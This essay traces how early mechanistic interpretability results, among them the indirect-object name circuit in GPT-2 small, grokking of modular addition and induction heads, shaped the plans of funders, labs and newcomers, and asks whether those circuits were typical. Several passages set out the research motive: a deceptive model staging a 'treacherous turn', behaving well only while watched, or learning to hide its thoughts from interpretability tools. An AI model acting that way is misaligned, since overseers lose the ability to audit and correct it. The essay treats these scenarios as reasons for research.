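The S-inhibition heads carry information about both which name to avoid and where that name is. To separate the two, the team copied these heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original run. Replacing the name information with a random name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position information reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". GPT-2 small therefore relies mostly on the position of the name to avoid and less on the name itself, which its correct answers alone would not have revealed.

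The induction heads also had an unexpected role in this circuit, helping to mark the position of the first "John". In the earlier work, they copied the token that came next, which here would be "went". A researcher who recognised an induction head and assumed it was copying as usual would have misunderstood it.

### Three tests of the name circuit

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They wrote $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the whole model and $C$ for the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves information about grammar but removes any about which name is repeated.

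Faithfulness compares the full model's performance, $F(M)$, with the circuit's, $F(C)$. The difference was 0.46, against a full-model score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a much simpler circuit, with only 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, did about as well, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness while missing much of the structure.

To see why, imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough by itself. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. The second circuit shows up only if the researcher removes the first from the model and the behaviour continues. Completeness generalises this test. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the difference

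$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike when they lose the same heads.

The team couldn't test every set of heads because there are too many. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or a whole class at a time, and better than the 13-head version. It failed when they searched greedily for the most damaging sets, building each set one head at a time. The worst difference was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, about as bad as the simpler circuit's result. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't explain what the sets had in common.

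The last criterion, minimality, requires every head to be necessary. For each of the 26 heads, the team found a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, but meeting it shows that no head in the circuit is irrelevant to the task.

The backup heads show why completeness is so hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The researchers suspected that this was due to dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

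The team also used the explanation to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. This kind of prediction is closer to what a safety auditor needs than a faithfulness score, because it identifies inputs on which the model is more likely to go wrong. But the researchers acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand what happened inside the model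 on them.

Their explanation also covers only attention heads, and the MLP layers stayed in place throughout the main experiments. Removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of these later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the wrong name scored higher. The team didn't know what these layers contributed, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found heads with more complicated behaviour than the name movers. The circuit still became a standard reference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads but credits the discovery to Anthropic.

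### Addition on a circle

The third study dealt with a much smaller network and explained it far more fully. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and the team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

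Networks trained this way exhibit "grokking". They quickly get every training example right but do badly on all other pairs, which suggests that they have memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, they rather suddenly become almost perfect on unseen pairs. Nanda wanted to know what the network had learned and whether the change was as sudden as it looked.

The network treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network first converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. Multiplying these together gives the position of the sum, by two identities from school trigonometry. With $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, these are

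$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$

The network then has to compare this position with every possible answer $c$. A third identity does so:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\theta+\varphi)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(\theta+\varphi)\sin(w_k c).$$

This last step is easy for a network because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each answer, which the output weights can store. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which is the condition for $c$ to be the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113 as a separate step because going all the way round the circle has the same effect.

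When the network adds 50 and 80, the difference $a+b-c$ for $c = 17$ is 113, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. For $c = 18$, the difference is 112. With frequency 1, this is one step short of a full turn, and the cosine is 0.998, only slightly lower than for the right answer. To make 17 a hundred times as likely as 18, the network would have to multiply these cosines by about 3,000. That would require large weights, which training discouraged through weight decay, a constant push towards zero.

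A higher frequency separates neighbours better but creates near-ties elsewhere. At frequency 14, 18 falls to 0.712, but 25 rises to 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency almost complete a whole turn. The network avoids the problem by adding several frequencies together. The main one that Nanda and colleagues studied used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the scores come out as follows:

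| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 alone | Frequency 14 alone | All five added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together at 17, and at every other number at least some of them lower the score. The next-highest scores are now 2.59, for both 33 and 1. Multiplying the scores by about 2 would make 17 a hundred times as likely as either. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat differently, but the principle is the same.

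### Checking the arithmetic network

Nearly everything in the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Following this first clue, the researchers looked for each step of the algorithm in the weights and activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, made up almost all of the weights from the neurons to the output. The formula $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, summed over those frequencies, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

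Ablation tests supported the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss, its prediction error. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts that the explanation left out were mostly noise. In another test, removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers.

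The evidence for the arithmetic circuit is stronger than the evidence Wang and colleagues had for their name circuit. The name circuit lost 13 per cent of the model's performance when it ran alone, but the arithmetic network performed better when the researchers removed everything they hadn't explained. They could also test the arithmetic network on every possible input, which is impossible for a model that takes English sentences.

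The researchers checked whether other networks learned the same method. Four more training runs, differing only in their random starting points, produced networks with three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies mostly differed between networks. The team also varied the amount of data, the number of layers and the modulus. Every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm, but the formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in one network's logits and only 64 per cent in another's. This is evidence for universality at the level of the algorithm, but a researcher would still have to work out the frequencies for each network.

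Knowing the algorithm let the team trace how the network had learned it. The team defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a visible jump in performance. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the key frequencies, and it shows how well the algorithm works at that point in training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the network can't use those frequencies. Memorisation hardly depends on them, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead.

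The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the trigonometric circuit until about pass 9,400, though its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance suddenly improved only in the third phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The algorithm was therefore in place well before anyone could have seen it in the network's behaviour.

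For safety, this was perhaps the most exciting result of the three, since researchers worry that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning. But the team could define its measures only because it had already taken the finished network apart and knew which frequencies to follow. One variant of excluded loss covers all 56 possible frequencies, so it doesn't require knowing the right ones, but it still requires knowing that the network will use this kind of algorithm. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come, that the analysis had taken a great deal of manual work, and that the measures applied only to small networks on this one task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, and notes that researchers typically derive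 these measures from the finished mechanism.

### What made these cases easier

The tasks in all three studies had a known right answer: B after the second A, "Mary", or 17. This gave the researchers a number to measure after every intervention and a place to start tracing backwards. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the Mary-and-John task again because the answer is a single token and researchers can control how the sentences vary. It's much harder to say which number should change when a model misleads someone over a long conversation.

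The algorithms were also short enough to describe in a few lines. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because they could see a simple way to solve it, so their success is weak evidence about behaviours for which nobody can suggest an algorithm beforehand. The arithmetic network is better evidence for reverse engineering in this respect, although its algorithm still fits in three equations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people might do such sums with simple carries, and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

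Narrow inputs also helped, less obviously, by hiding whatever else the components do. On random repeated tokens, most of the name movers, backup heads and negative heads also affect the next prediction, although there are no names to find. Sharkey and colleagues note more generally that attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. The labels in the name circuit therefore describe what those heads do in one kind of sentence, and "name mover" may poorly describe what a head does on ordinary text.

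Finally, the models were small enough to search thoroughly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so the team could test each one. It was also orders of magnitude smaller than the leading language models of 2022. Only Olsson and colleagues made a claim about large models and general text, and their evidence was weakest there.

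## How did these results enter the plans of funders, laboratories and newcomers?

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for alignment projects on deep-learning systems in October 2021, two months before the first of the language-model results appeared. Olah wrote the request's section on interpretability, where he could cite only one of the four case studies, the curve detectors.

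### The 2021 request for proposals

In *Interpretability*, Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for a known problem and try to train it away, but they can't do that with a problem nobody has thought of. The extreme case is a "treacherous turn", in which a model understands how its training works, behaves well until training ends and then pursues other goals. Engineers catch unexpected faults in software partly by reading the code, and Olah wanted auditors to do the same with networks.

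Olah cited the Circuits articles as proof that people could reverse-engineer networks "at least on a small scale". His example closer to safety was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, in which researchers had found neurons related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and other personal characteristics. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely, and an LGBT neuron did the same for "I feel accepted". Most work on bias focused on a couple of categories, such as race and gender, so Olah considered this a proof of concept that interpretability could reveal unanticipated problems. The example is fair but mild, because the associations weren't concealed and anyone who thought to test for them could probably have found them without looking inside the model.

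Olah's conditions for a good proposal closely matched the curve-detector work. He preferred a rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a network to a looser understanding of the whole. Methods had to work on standard, widely used networks and be able to discover algorithms that nobody expected. They also needed a plausible path to explaining a whole network without the effort growing exponentially with model size.

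The aspirational goal was to reverse-engineer one modern network completely. Olah suggested three ways to decide whether someone had done so:

1. The researcher has an explanation of every neuron and can show that it is correct layer by layer. If the explanations for one layer are right, the weights must produce the features claimed for the next.
2. The researcher can explain every weight, ideally well enough to predict some of them before looking.
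3. The researcher can write the whole network by hand, without consulting the original.

He thought that researchers had roughly met all three standards for the curve circuits. He considered InceptionV1 the closest of any network to being fully understood, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its neurons were understood, which matches his estimate from the year before. He also argued that fully explaining a network would be politically useful, because society might invest much more in reverse engineering once someone had shown that it could be completed.

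Olah named scale as the main weakness. The curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters, was the largest anyone had reverse-engineered. In an interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared it with language models that had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Olah hoped to close the gap by finding structure that simplifies a network, as symmetry had simplified early vision by a factor of up to 50. Very roughly, that would take nearly four savings of that size multiplied together. He also gave an example, which he labelled as fictional, in which researchers discover that just 0.1 per cent of a language model handles social reasoning, so an auditor worried about deception could ignore the rest.

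In the interview, Olah said he was optimistic about scaling anyway. Larger models might be easier to understand in some respects, recurring patterns might save a lot of work, and society might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough. He also described what interpretability could offer if it fell short. Researchers might understand only one aspect of a powerful model, such as whether it was manipulating someone. They might catch dangerous behaviour only some of the time, but that would still give developers a chance to start again. At the least, they might learn how common safety problems were becoming as models grew. These weaker hopes matter for judging the field because evidence that full understanding is out of reach doesn't count much against them.

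### Paul Christiano's response

A week after the call, Paul Christiano published *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He called himself "not at all an expert" on interpretability. Earlier in 2021, a commenter on the essay *Transparency and AGI safety* had described him as a well-informed researcher who was less interested in the subject than many of his colleagues. By November he was "significantly more interested and optimistic" about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years before, and he gave Olah much of the credit for championing it in the meantime.

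Christiano's main fear was that a powerful AI would do something deliberately destructive. With a reasonably complete account of the model's thinking, people could see if it was behaving well only because they were watching, which would at least be a warning. Interpretability also had a part in many proposals for training safe systems, and Christiano took this as a sign of its importance even though he didn't know which proposals would work. Like Olah, he accepted that training a model against an interpretability tool would lead it to hide its thoughts. But many uses wouldn't create that pressure, and he suspected that a model would find it very hard to hide its thinking without such pressure.

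Christiano wanted researchers to concentrate on tiny parts of networks, if anything even more than Olah did. Christiano gave several reasons not to worry about scale yet:

- Researchers almost never understood any part of a network well. They didn't have good methods that merely became too expensive on large models.
- If nothing else worked, AI could probably automate the literal steps a human researcher takes, cheaply enough to apply them to the largest models.
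- Each worked example would teach researchers more about the method and about how networks are organised, and might show them how to write an algorithm that scales.
- If computing cost were the only obstacle, interpretability would be one of the easiest parts of machine learning, and he would expect extremely rapid progress.

Christiano also said he would change his mind and tell researchers to focus on scale if they had explained many small circuits and the work still wasn't getting easier or producing general lessons. Starting with small circuits is sensible for a young field, but a few early successes can't distinguish a method that will scale from one that won't, because he expected small successes to come first either way.

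Christiano was most excited by a preliminary experiment in *Curve Circuits* that went beyond the tests on drawn curves. Cammarata and colleagues zeroed the curve neurons inside InceptionV1, and its accuracy fell by 3.3 per cent. Replacing those neurons with the handmade curve detectors recovered half of that loss. Christiano thought that replacing part of a network without reducing its performance would be much stronger evidence than anything else researchers knew about neural networks.

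But he had serious reservations about this result. The sample was so small that the recovery could have been noise, although he doubted that all of it was. Recovering half the loss might also be less impressive than it sounds. If zeroing a neuron badly disrupts later layers, a replacement that matches only the neuron's crude statistics could undo half the damage. He expected more work to give much cleaner results, since the handmade version worked only in greyscale and the team had spent little time on the experiment.

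His broadest warning was that curve detectors might be "one of the easiest circuits", and that replacing even one randomly chosen neuron in an image model could be much harder. He didn't want researchers to start with a random neuron, but he thought they would learn how much harder it was as they worked through more examples. He recommended that newcomers first "finish the job" on curves. They could replace a neuron with any efficient program they understood, not only with handmade weights, and study the program's mistakes to improve it. Then they should try a similarly complex neuron.

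Christiano was also wary of moving to large models too early. He suggested that as models grow, their most interpretable parts may become easier to understand while their least interpretable parts become harder. He therefore doubted Olah's curve, in which models become easier to understand as they approach human level. If Christiano was right, researchers could publish more impressive case studies even as the parts an auditor most needs to understand became harder to explain. He expected many neurons to be "complicated messes" with no simple explanation.

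### Anthropic's early plans

Interpretability was part of Anthropic's plan from the beginning. When the company announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, it listed circuit-based interpretability among seven lines of research its team had previously worked on (Anthropic, 2021). The company said it would use the money to develop large systems that were steerable, interpretable and robust.

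The next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, raised $580 million in April 2022. By then Anthropic's researchers had published their work on induction heads. Anthropic told investors and the public that it had made progress in reverse-engineering small language models mathematically and had "begun to understand the source of pattern-matching behavior in large language models". The second claim presumably refers to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had rated their evidence about large models as only medium and correlational, but the announcement left this out. Investors were buying a share of a company that built language models, and Anthropic planned to spend much of the money on infrastructure for large-scale experiments, so the size of the round doesn't show how much investors valued circuits research.

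Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was more specific about the role interpretability might play. It described a range of scenarios. In the easiest, existing training methods are enough to make advanced AI safe, and in the hardest, nobody can make it safe. In the "medium-hard" cases in between, success at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet". The company also listed interpretability among four areas of research it was most excited about. Calling interpretability the best bet in medium-hard cases is a weaker claim than predicting that it will work, but readers could easily drop the condition when repeating the phrase.

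Olah made the case in person in February 2023. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said that a longtime colleague had once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was "bullshit". He answered largely with the curve detectors, which he said stood up to "extremely rigorous investigation". He then described the most ambitious goal for safety, which was to show that a model has no features that would, in any situation, contribute to it deliberately doing something harmful.

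Superposition worried Olah most. A feature that is very rarely active could be an undiscovered direction along which the model behaves completely differently. The problem is worse in language models because so many of their features are rare. He guessed that his own name, which some models recognise, might come up once in a hundred million tokens, whereas a single photograph contains many vertical edges.

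Olah was more optimistic about scale than about superposition, but his evidence came mostly from the early layers of image models, where researchers can see in the weights that related features group together. This grouping fades in later layers, and his team hadn't seen it in language models. Olah attributed this to superposition and predicted that the grouping would reappear once researchers could undo the superposition. Language models could also simply have less of this grouping. Researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right until they could separate the features, so Olah's optimism about scale depended on solving superposition.

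Three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) set out what he hoped to build once superposition was solved. Induction heads featured prominently because they linked a small mechanism to a visible bump in a model's overall learning curve. He speculated that many other circuits might do the same on a smaller scale, and that the smooth improvement of larger models might be the sum of many circuits forming. If researchers knew which circuits depend on which others, they might be able to explain both how models learn and why they improve with size. Olah knew this was a lot to build on one example. He called the ideas in the essay "extremely speculative" and gave the safety goal "a significant chance of not working".

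Olah also discussed Christiano's fallback, in which AI does the interpreting. He thought there was a significant chance it would become very important, but he preferred analysis that people could do themselves. If one AI audits another, people have to trust the auditor, and the auditor might fail in the same situations as the safety methods it is supposed to check.

### Redwood Research tries to scale up the people

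The most direct attempt to turn the case studies into a research programme was REMIX, which Redwood Research announced in October 2022. Redwood planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month and pay them to explain behaviours of small language models, probably GPT-2 small. Participants didn't need experience in interpretability.

Redwood started then because it had just explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, and had studied induction heads and a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. It acknowledged that the name circuit was much less thoroughly understood than the curve detectors. But the result suggested that transformers have "some crisp circuits that can be located and described", and Redwood wanted to know how often this was true of other behaviours and models.

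Redwood also had a new way to check the work of so many beginners, called causal scrubbing. It tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then measuring how much worse the model performs. The test can rule out explanations but can't confirm them. Redwood had expected research by a large group to be unreliable because there was no agreed standard of evidence. It now required causal scrubbing for all serious results.

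Participants would learn the method on the same examples that had inspired the programme. In the first week, they would reproduce results on induction heads on Tuesday, test them with causal scrubbing on Wednesday, move on to the bracket-checking model on Thursday, and reproduce parts of the name circuit on Friday.

In the announcement, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, warned that this kind of work was "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because it is easier to see there. Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. Shlegeris suspected that most of what language models do is more like choosing between "is" and "was", where a first attempt had found a huge number of small effects and no simple algorithm. He still thought more examples were useful, but found it plausible that they would become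 less useful after about ten more projects.

Shlegeris also said he thought the research would probably be worth the money. But because there were strong reasons for scepticism, Redwood based its decision to go ahead partly on "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people and learning to run large projects. It had already trained people in its general machine-learning bootcamp, which had 28 participants in January 2022. Redwood expected to have about 40 places in the next one, according to the call for applications, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for alignment*.

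### Reasons and starter problems for newcomers

Neel Nanda did more than almost anyone else to bring new people into the field. In early 2022, while working at Anthropic, he wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which collects 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He credited several of them to Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views.

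A small discussion group rated ways that interpretability could help make AI safe. It gave the highest rating to speeding up other alignment research by showing why a model gives bad answers. Checking a model for deception came second, and auditing a finished model for problems in general came third. Microscope AI finished near the bottom, just ahead of better regulation and cooperation between developers. Nanda warned people not to take these quick ratings seriously.

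The discussion also exposed a disagreement about when to use interpretability tools on models that might be deceptive. Nanda preferred to use them only after training. A model gets feedback on its outputs but none on how it represents its thoughts, so even a very capable deceiver might not know how to hide them. He compared this to learning that aliens can read your mind, but having no idea what they see. Others replied that a model might learn to avoid thinking about deception while deceiving. They preferred to use the tools during training, to steer the model away from deception before it became skilled at it. Nanda worried that this pressure would make the tools stop working. Finished circuits such as those for curves or names don't help much with this question, because nothing had pushed those models to hide anything.

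Only one of the arguments on the list mentions a canonical circuit. Nanda cited the sudden formation of induction heads as evidence that models can gain abilities quickly during training, which might help people predict how future systems will develop. The other arguments could have been written in much the same way in 2019. Nanda later wrote that he had spent one to three hours on the post, and that he went back and forth on whether researchers should think much about theories of impact or just try to do good science.

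The case studies were more prominent in Nanda's teaching. At the end of 2022 he published a beginner's guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, and began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of research questions for newcomers. The guide and the series' instalment on image models both linked to Olah's prompt for Open Philanthropy. When Filan (2023) interviewed Nanda for a podcast in February, they mainly discussed transformer circuits, induction heads and grokking. Olah ended his talk that month by suggesting that Nanda's annotated reading list might be the best place to start.

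Newcomers were learning the subject from a small number of closely connected people. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still described the most accessible introductions as "scattered in a blog or list format", and its examples included several by Olah and Nanda. Nanda went on to train researchers. Applicants to his 2025 programme, announced in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, had to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 would go through five weeks of paid online training, and about eight of them would continue to a 12-week research project.

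By 2026, at least one course had largely moved on from the original examples. MAIA's *Week 6*, a syllabus from a student AI alignment group at MIT, concentrates on newer methods, including attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Its recommended and further reading includes *Interpretability Dreams* but none of the four canonical studies, so students can read about the hopes that grew out of those studies without reading the studies themselves. The reading also includes a long critique of interpretability's theories of impact, and the week ends with an argument by Nanda that interpretability will not reliably catch deceptive AI.

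### Did the circuits cause the expectations?

Safety researchers wanted interpretability before the circuit discoveries, and their arguments for it didn't depend on those discoveries. Olah drew his hopeful curve in about 2017, and Hubinger described his plans for auditing models in 2019. Many other safety researchers wanted to look inside models because they feared deception. *Transparency and AGI safety*, published in January 2021, pointed out that Hubinger had reviewed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and that to keep a model's goals on track, each relied on either good interpretability or a "myopic" system, which doesn't pursue long-term aims. A commenter replied that many alignment researchers already agreed that transparency was useful, and that few worked on it partly because they didn't yet know what to look for.

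The circuits changed some people's minds about whether the work was possible. *Transparency and AGI safety* called it a "surprising and nontrivial discovery" that tracing circuits was tractable at least some of the time. Redwood wrote that its recent progress made reliable explanations "a lot more plausible". Without an experiment, the clearest evidence of influence is Christiano's account of his earlier belief and the result that counted against it. He would have guessed that the neurons of existing networks were quite polysemantic, but the successful replacement of curve neurons suggested to him that he was mistaken, and that networks might stay simpler for longer than he had expected.

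This evidence is easy to overcount, though, because a handful of people account for most of the documents. Several of these people were already committed to interpretability before they had a circuit to cite. Olah wrote the prompt for Open Philanthropy about his own research programme, so it is not simply a funder's endorsement of circuits. Redwood was citing its own results, and Nanda had worked on Olah's team. Christiano was more independent of the curve research, but he sat on Redwood's board.

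The grants and investments are even weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $10 million in 2021 and a similar sum in 2022. But Redwood's first major project was on training models to avoid harmful outputs, and the first grant came before it discovered the name circuit. About a third of Redwood's funding went to a shared office. These totals don't show how much a funder would have paid for circuits research alone.

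Circuits research also spread for practical reasons that had little to do with whether it would make AI safe. Olah recommended studying new features and circuits as a low-risk starter project, since a researcher could reliably find something interesting. He told his 2023 audience that superposition was also a good problem for people without much computing power. Someone who knew some Python and linear algebra could start on GPT-2 small, and Redwood would pay for housing. Another reason to send newcomers to the field, according to the commenter on *Transparency and AGI safety*, was that it did less than most AI research to make models more capable. These advantages could fill a training programme even if its organisers agreed with Shlegeris that the easy cases were unrepresentative, which is more or less what happened at Redwood.

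Some of the optimism may also have come from readers. Olah, Christiano and Shlegeris all presented the case studies as evidence that parts of a network can be understood, and wrote about scale and safety as hopes or open problems. Readers who concluded that circuits had shown interpretability would make AI safe went further than any of them. At times, people seem to have been more enthusiastic than the argument justified. The organiser of a summer 2023 workshop session, described in *Impact stories for model internals*, found that many of the attending researchers were already excited about studying models' internals, and designed an exercise to help them work out exactly what they were aiming for and why. But the researchers who wrote about circuits also bear some responsibility, because they often presented finished circuits and distant hopes in the same document, and Anthropic's 2022 announcement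 was less careful than the paper behind it.

Without the curve detectors, Olah would probably still have argued for interpretability, and the fear of deceptive models would have given him an audience. But he would have had much less to offer people who doubted it could be done, and Redwood would have had no obvious exercises for its first week. The circuits probably had their largest effect on what researchers thought they could do next and on what newcomers practised. This practice may have raised expectations further, since a beginner who spends a week reproducing successful explanations sees the method work every day. A good test would have been to survey REMIX participants before and after their own projects, which dealt with behaviours nobody had yet explained.

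## Were the famous circuits typical, and have the explanations held up?

The newcomers at Redwood practised on behaviours that other people had already explained. Researchers had picked these famous circuits partly because they looked clean, and published them because closer study confirmed it, so nobody could tell the newcomers how many other behaviours would be as clean.

### The selection argument

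The four canonical circuits are good evidence that circuits exist, since one well-checked case is enough for that, but they are weak evidence about the average behaviour of a network. Researchers who publish four clean circuits may have tried five behaviours and failed once, or tried 100 and failed 96 times. If the failures go unpublished, readers can't tell which. Even a full record of attempts would overstate the usual success rate if the researchers had tried only behaviours that looked easy.

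The researchers were fairly open about choosing easy cases. Wang and colleagues could see a simple solution to the name task before they began, and Christiano had warned that curve circuits might be among the easiest.

In 2023, a critic within AI safety research argued that the published pictures of what neurons respond to were easy to describe, but typical pictures from a deep layer of a similar image classifier were much less clear. The critic also objected that the papers didn't explain why they studied these tasks rather than others, so some results could be the few successes among many attempts. The tasks also had trivial solutions, which made the mechanisms easy to guess. Developers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so in the critic's view, the failures that matter for safety probably won't have mechanisms that anyone can guess.

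The critic also pointed out that part of a network can perform a task without being the part that normally does it. Other researchers had "trained" networks just by deleting the weights that didn't help. Searching a large network for a part that performs a task may be much the same thing. But the critic accepted that the curve and modular-addition studies left little room for plausible doubt about how those particular networks worked, and objected mainly that the studies were unrepresentative and hadn't produced useful tools.

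The usual reply is that sciences start with simple cases. Geneticists learned about heredity from peas and fruit flies, and few people would say they should have started with human intelligence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a related defence, comparing sceptics to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. But it also urges researchers to work on problems that matter, not only toy ones.

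Fruit flies were useful because other laboratories could repeat the results and because flies share much of their biology with other animals. Circuits may not have these advantages. The reply succeeds only if explanations of simple networks survive tests that their discoverers didn't run, and similar mechanisms turn up elsewhere. Practice on easy cases should also make it easier to explain behaviours that weren't chosen for their neatness. Researchers have since gathered a fair amount of evidence on the first two conditions by going back to the same circuits.

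### Induction heads on ordinary text

Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* tested the standard account of induction heads by swapping activations. If a head ignores some input, taking that input from an unrelated text instead should not make the model's predictions worse.

For *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team used a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. It ran the model on web text, looking only at places where the latest token was one after which copying tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from unrelated text. An explanation's score is how much of that gap it restores:

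$$\text{score} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160},$$

where $L$ is the loss after the team has scrambled everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

In the standard account of an induction head, what the head looks for depends only on the current token, it finds matches using only the previous-token head's output, and it copies only the matched token. Enforcing these three claims one at a time gave scores of 51, 79 and 90 per cent. Enforcing them all together gave 35 per cent, or a loss of about 0.194, so the account missed most of what made these heads useful.

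Redwood then improved the explanation in stages. Allowing for the average effect of all the first-layer heads raised the score to 62 per cent, and letting the heads match on the last three tokens raised it to 76 per cent. The longer match makes sense because the model reads "Dursley" as "D", "urs" and "ley", and matching both "D" and "urs" is a better reason to predict "ley" than matching "urs" alone. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving those heads and the previous-token head untouched gave 91 per cent, but an explanation that leaves more of the model untouched is less specific. A more specific version reached 86 per cent.

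Researchers who had worked on the induction-heads paper guessed roughly how well the simple account would score before they saw the result, so they evidently knew that it was a simplification. The account of the mechanism on repeated random tokens still holds. On ordinary text, that mechanism is the core of a messier one, even in a two-layer model.

### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

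Olsson and colleagues had made the much bigger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. An early reason to doubt this came from research on function vectors, which are compact representations of a task, such as naming a country's capital, that researchers can extract from certain attention heads. Adding one to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the heads that mattered most for these tasks didn't behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens.

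Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both as an induction head and as a function-vector head. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of induction heads and the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was only 5 to 15 per cent. But heads that scored well on one measure usually scored fairly well on the other. Removing the best induction heads will therefore damage the function-vector mechanism too, and an experimenter may attribute the effect to induction alone.

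To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it a lot. This difference grew with model size.

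Much of the conflict with the earlier work comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's predictions late and early in a text. Using this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as the models grew. The original paper may therefore have been broadly right about its own measure, but it was a poor guide to in-context learning in the usual sense of picking up a task from examples, or few-shot learning.

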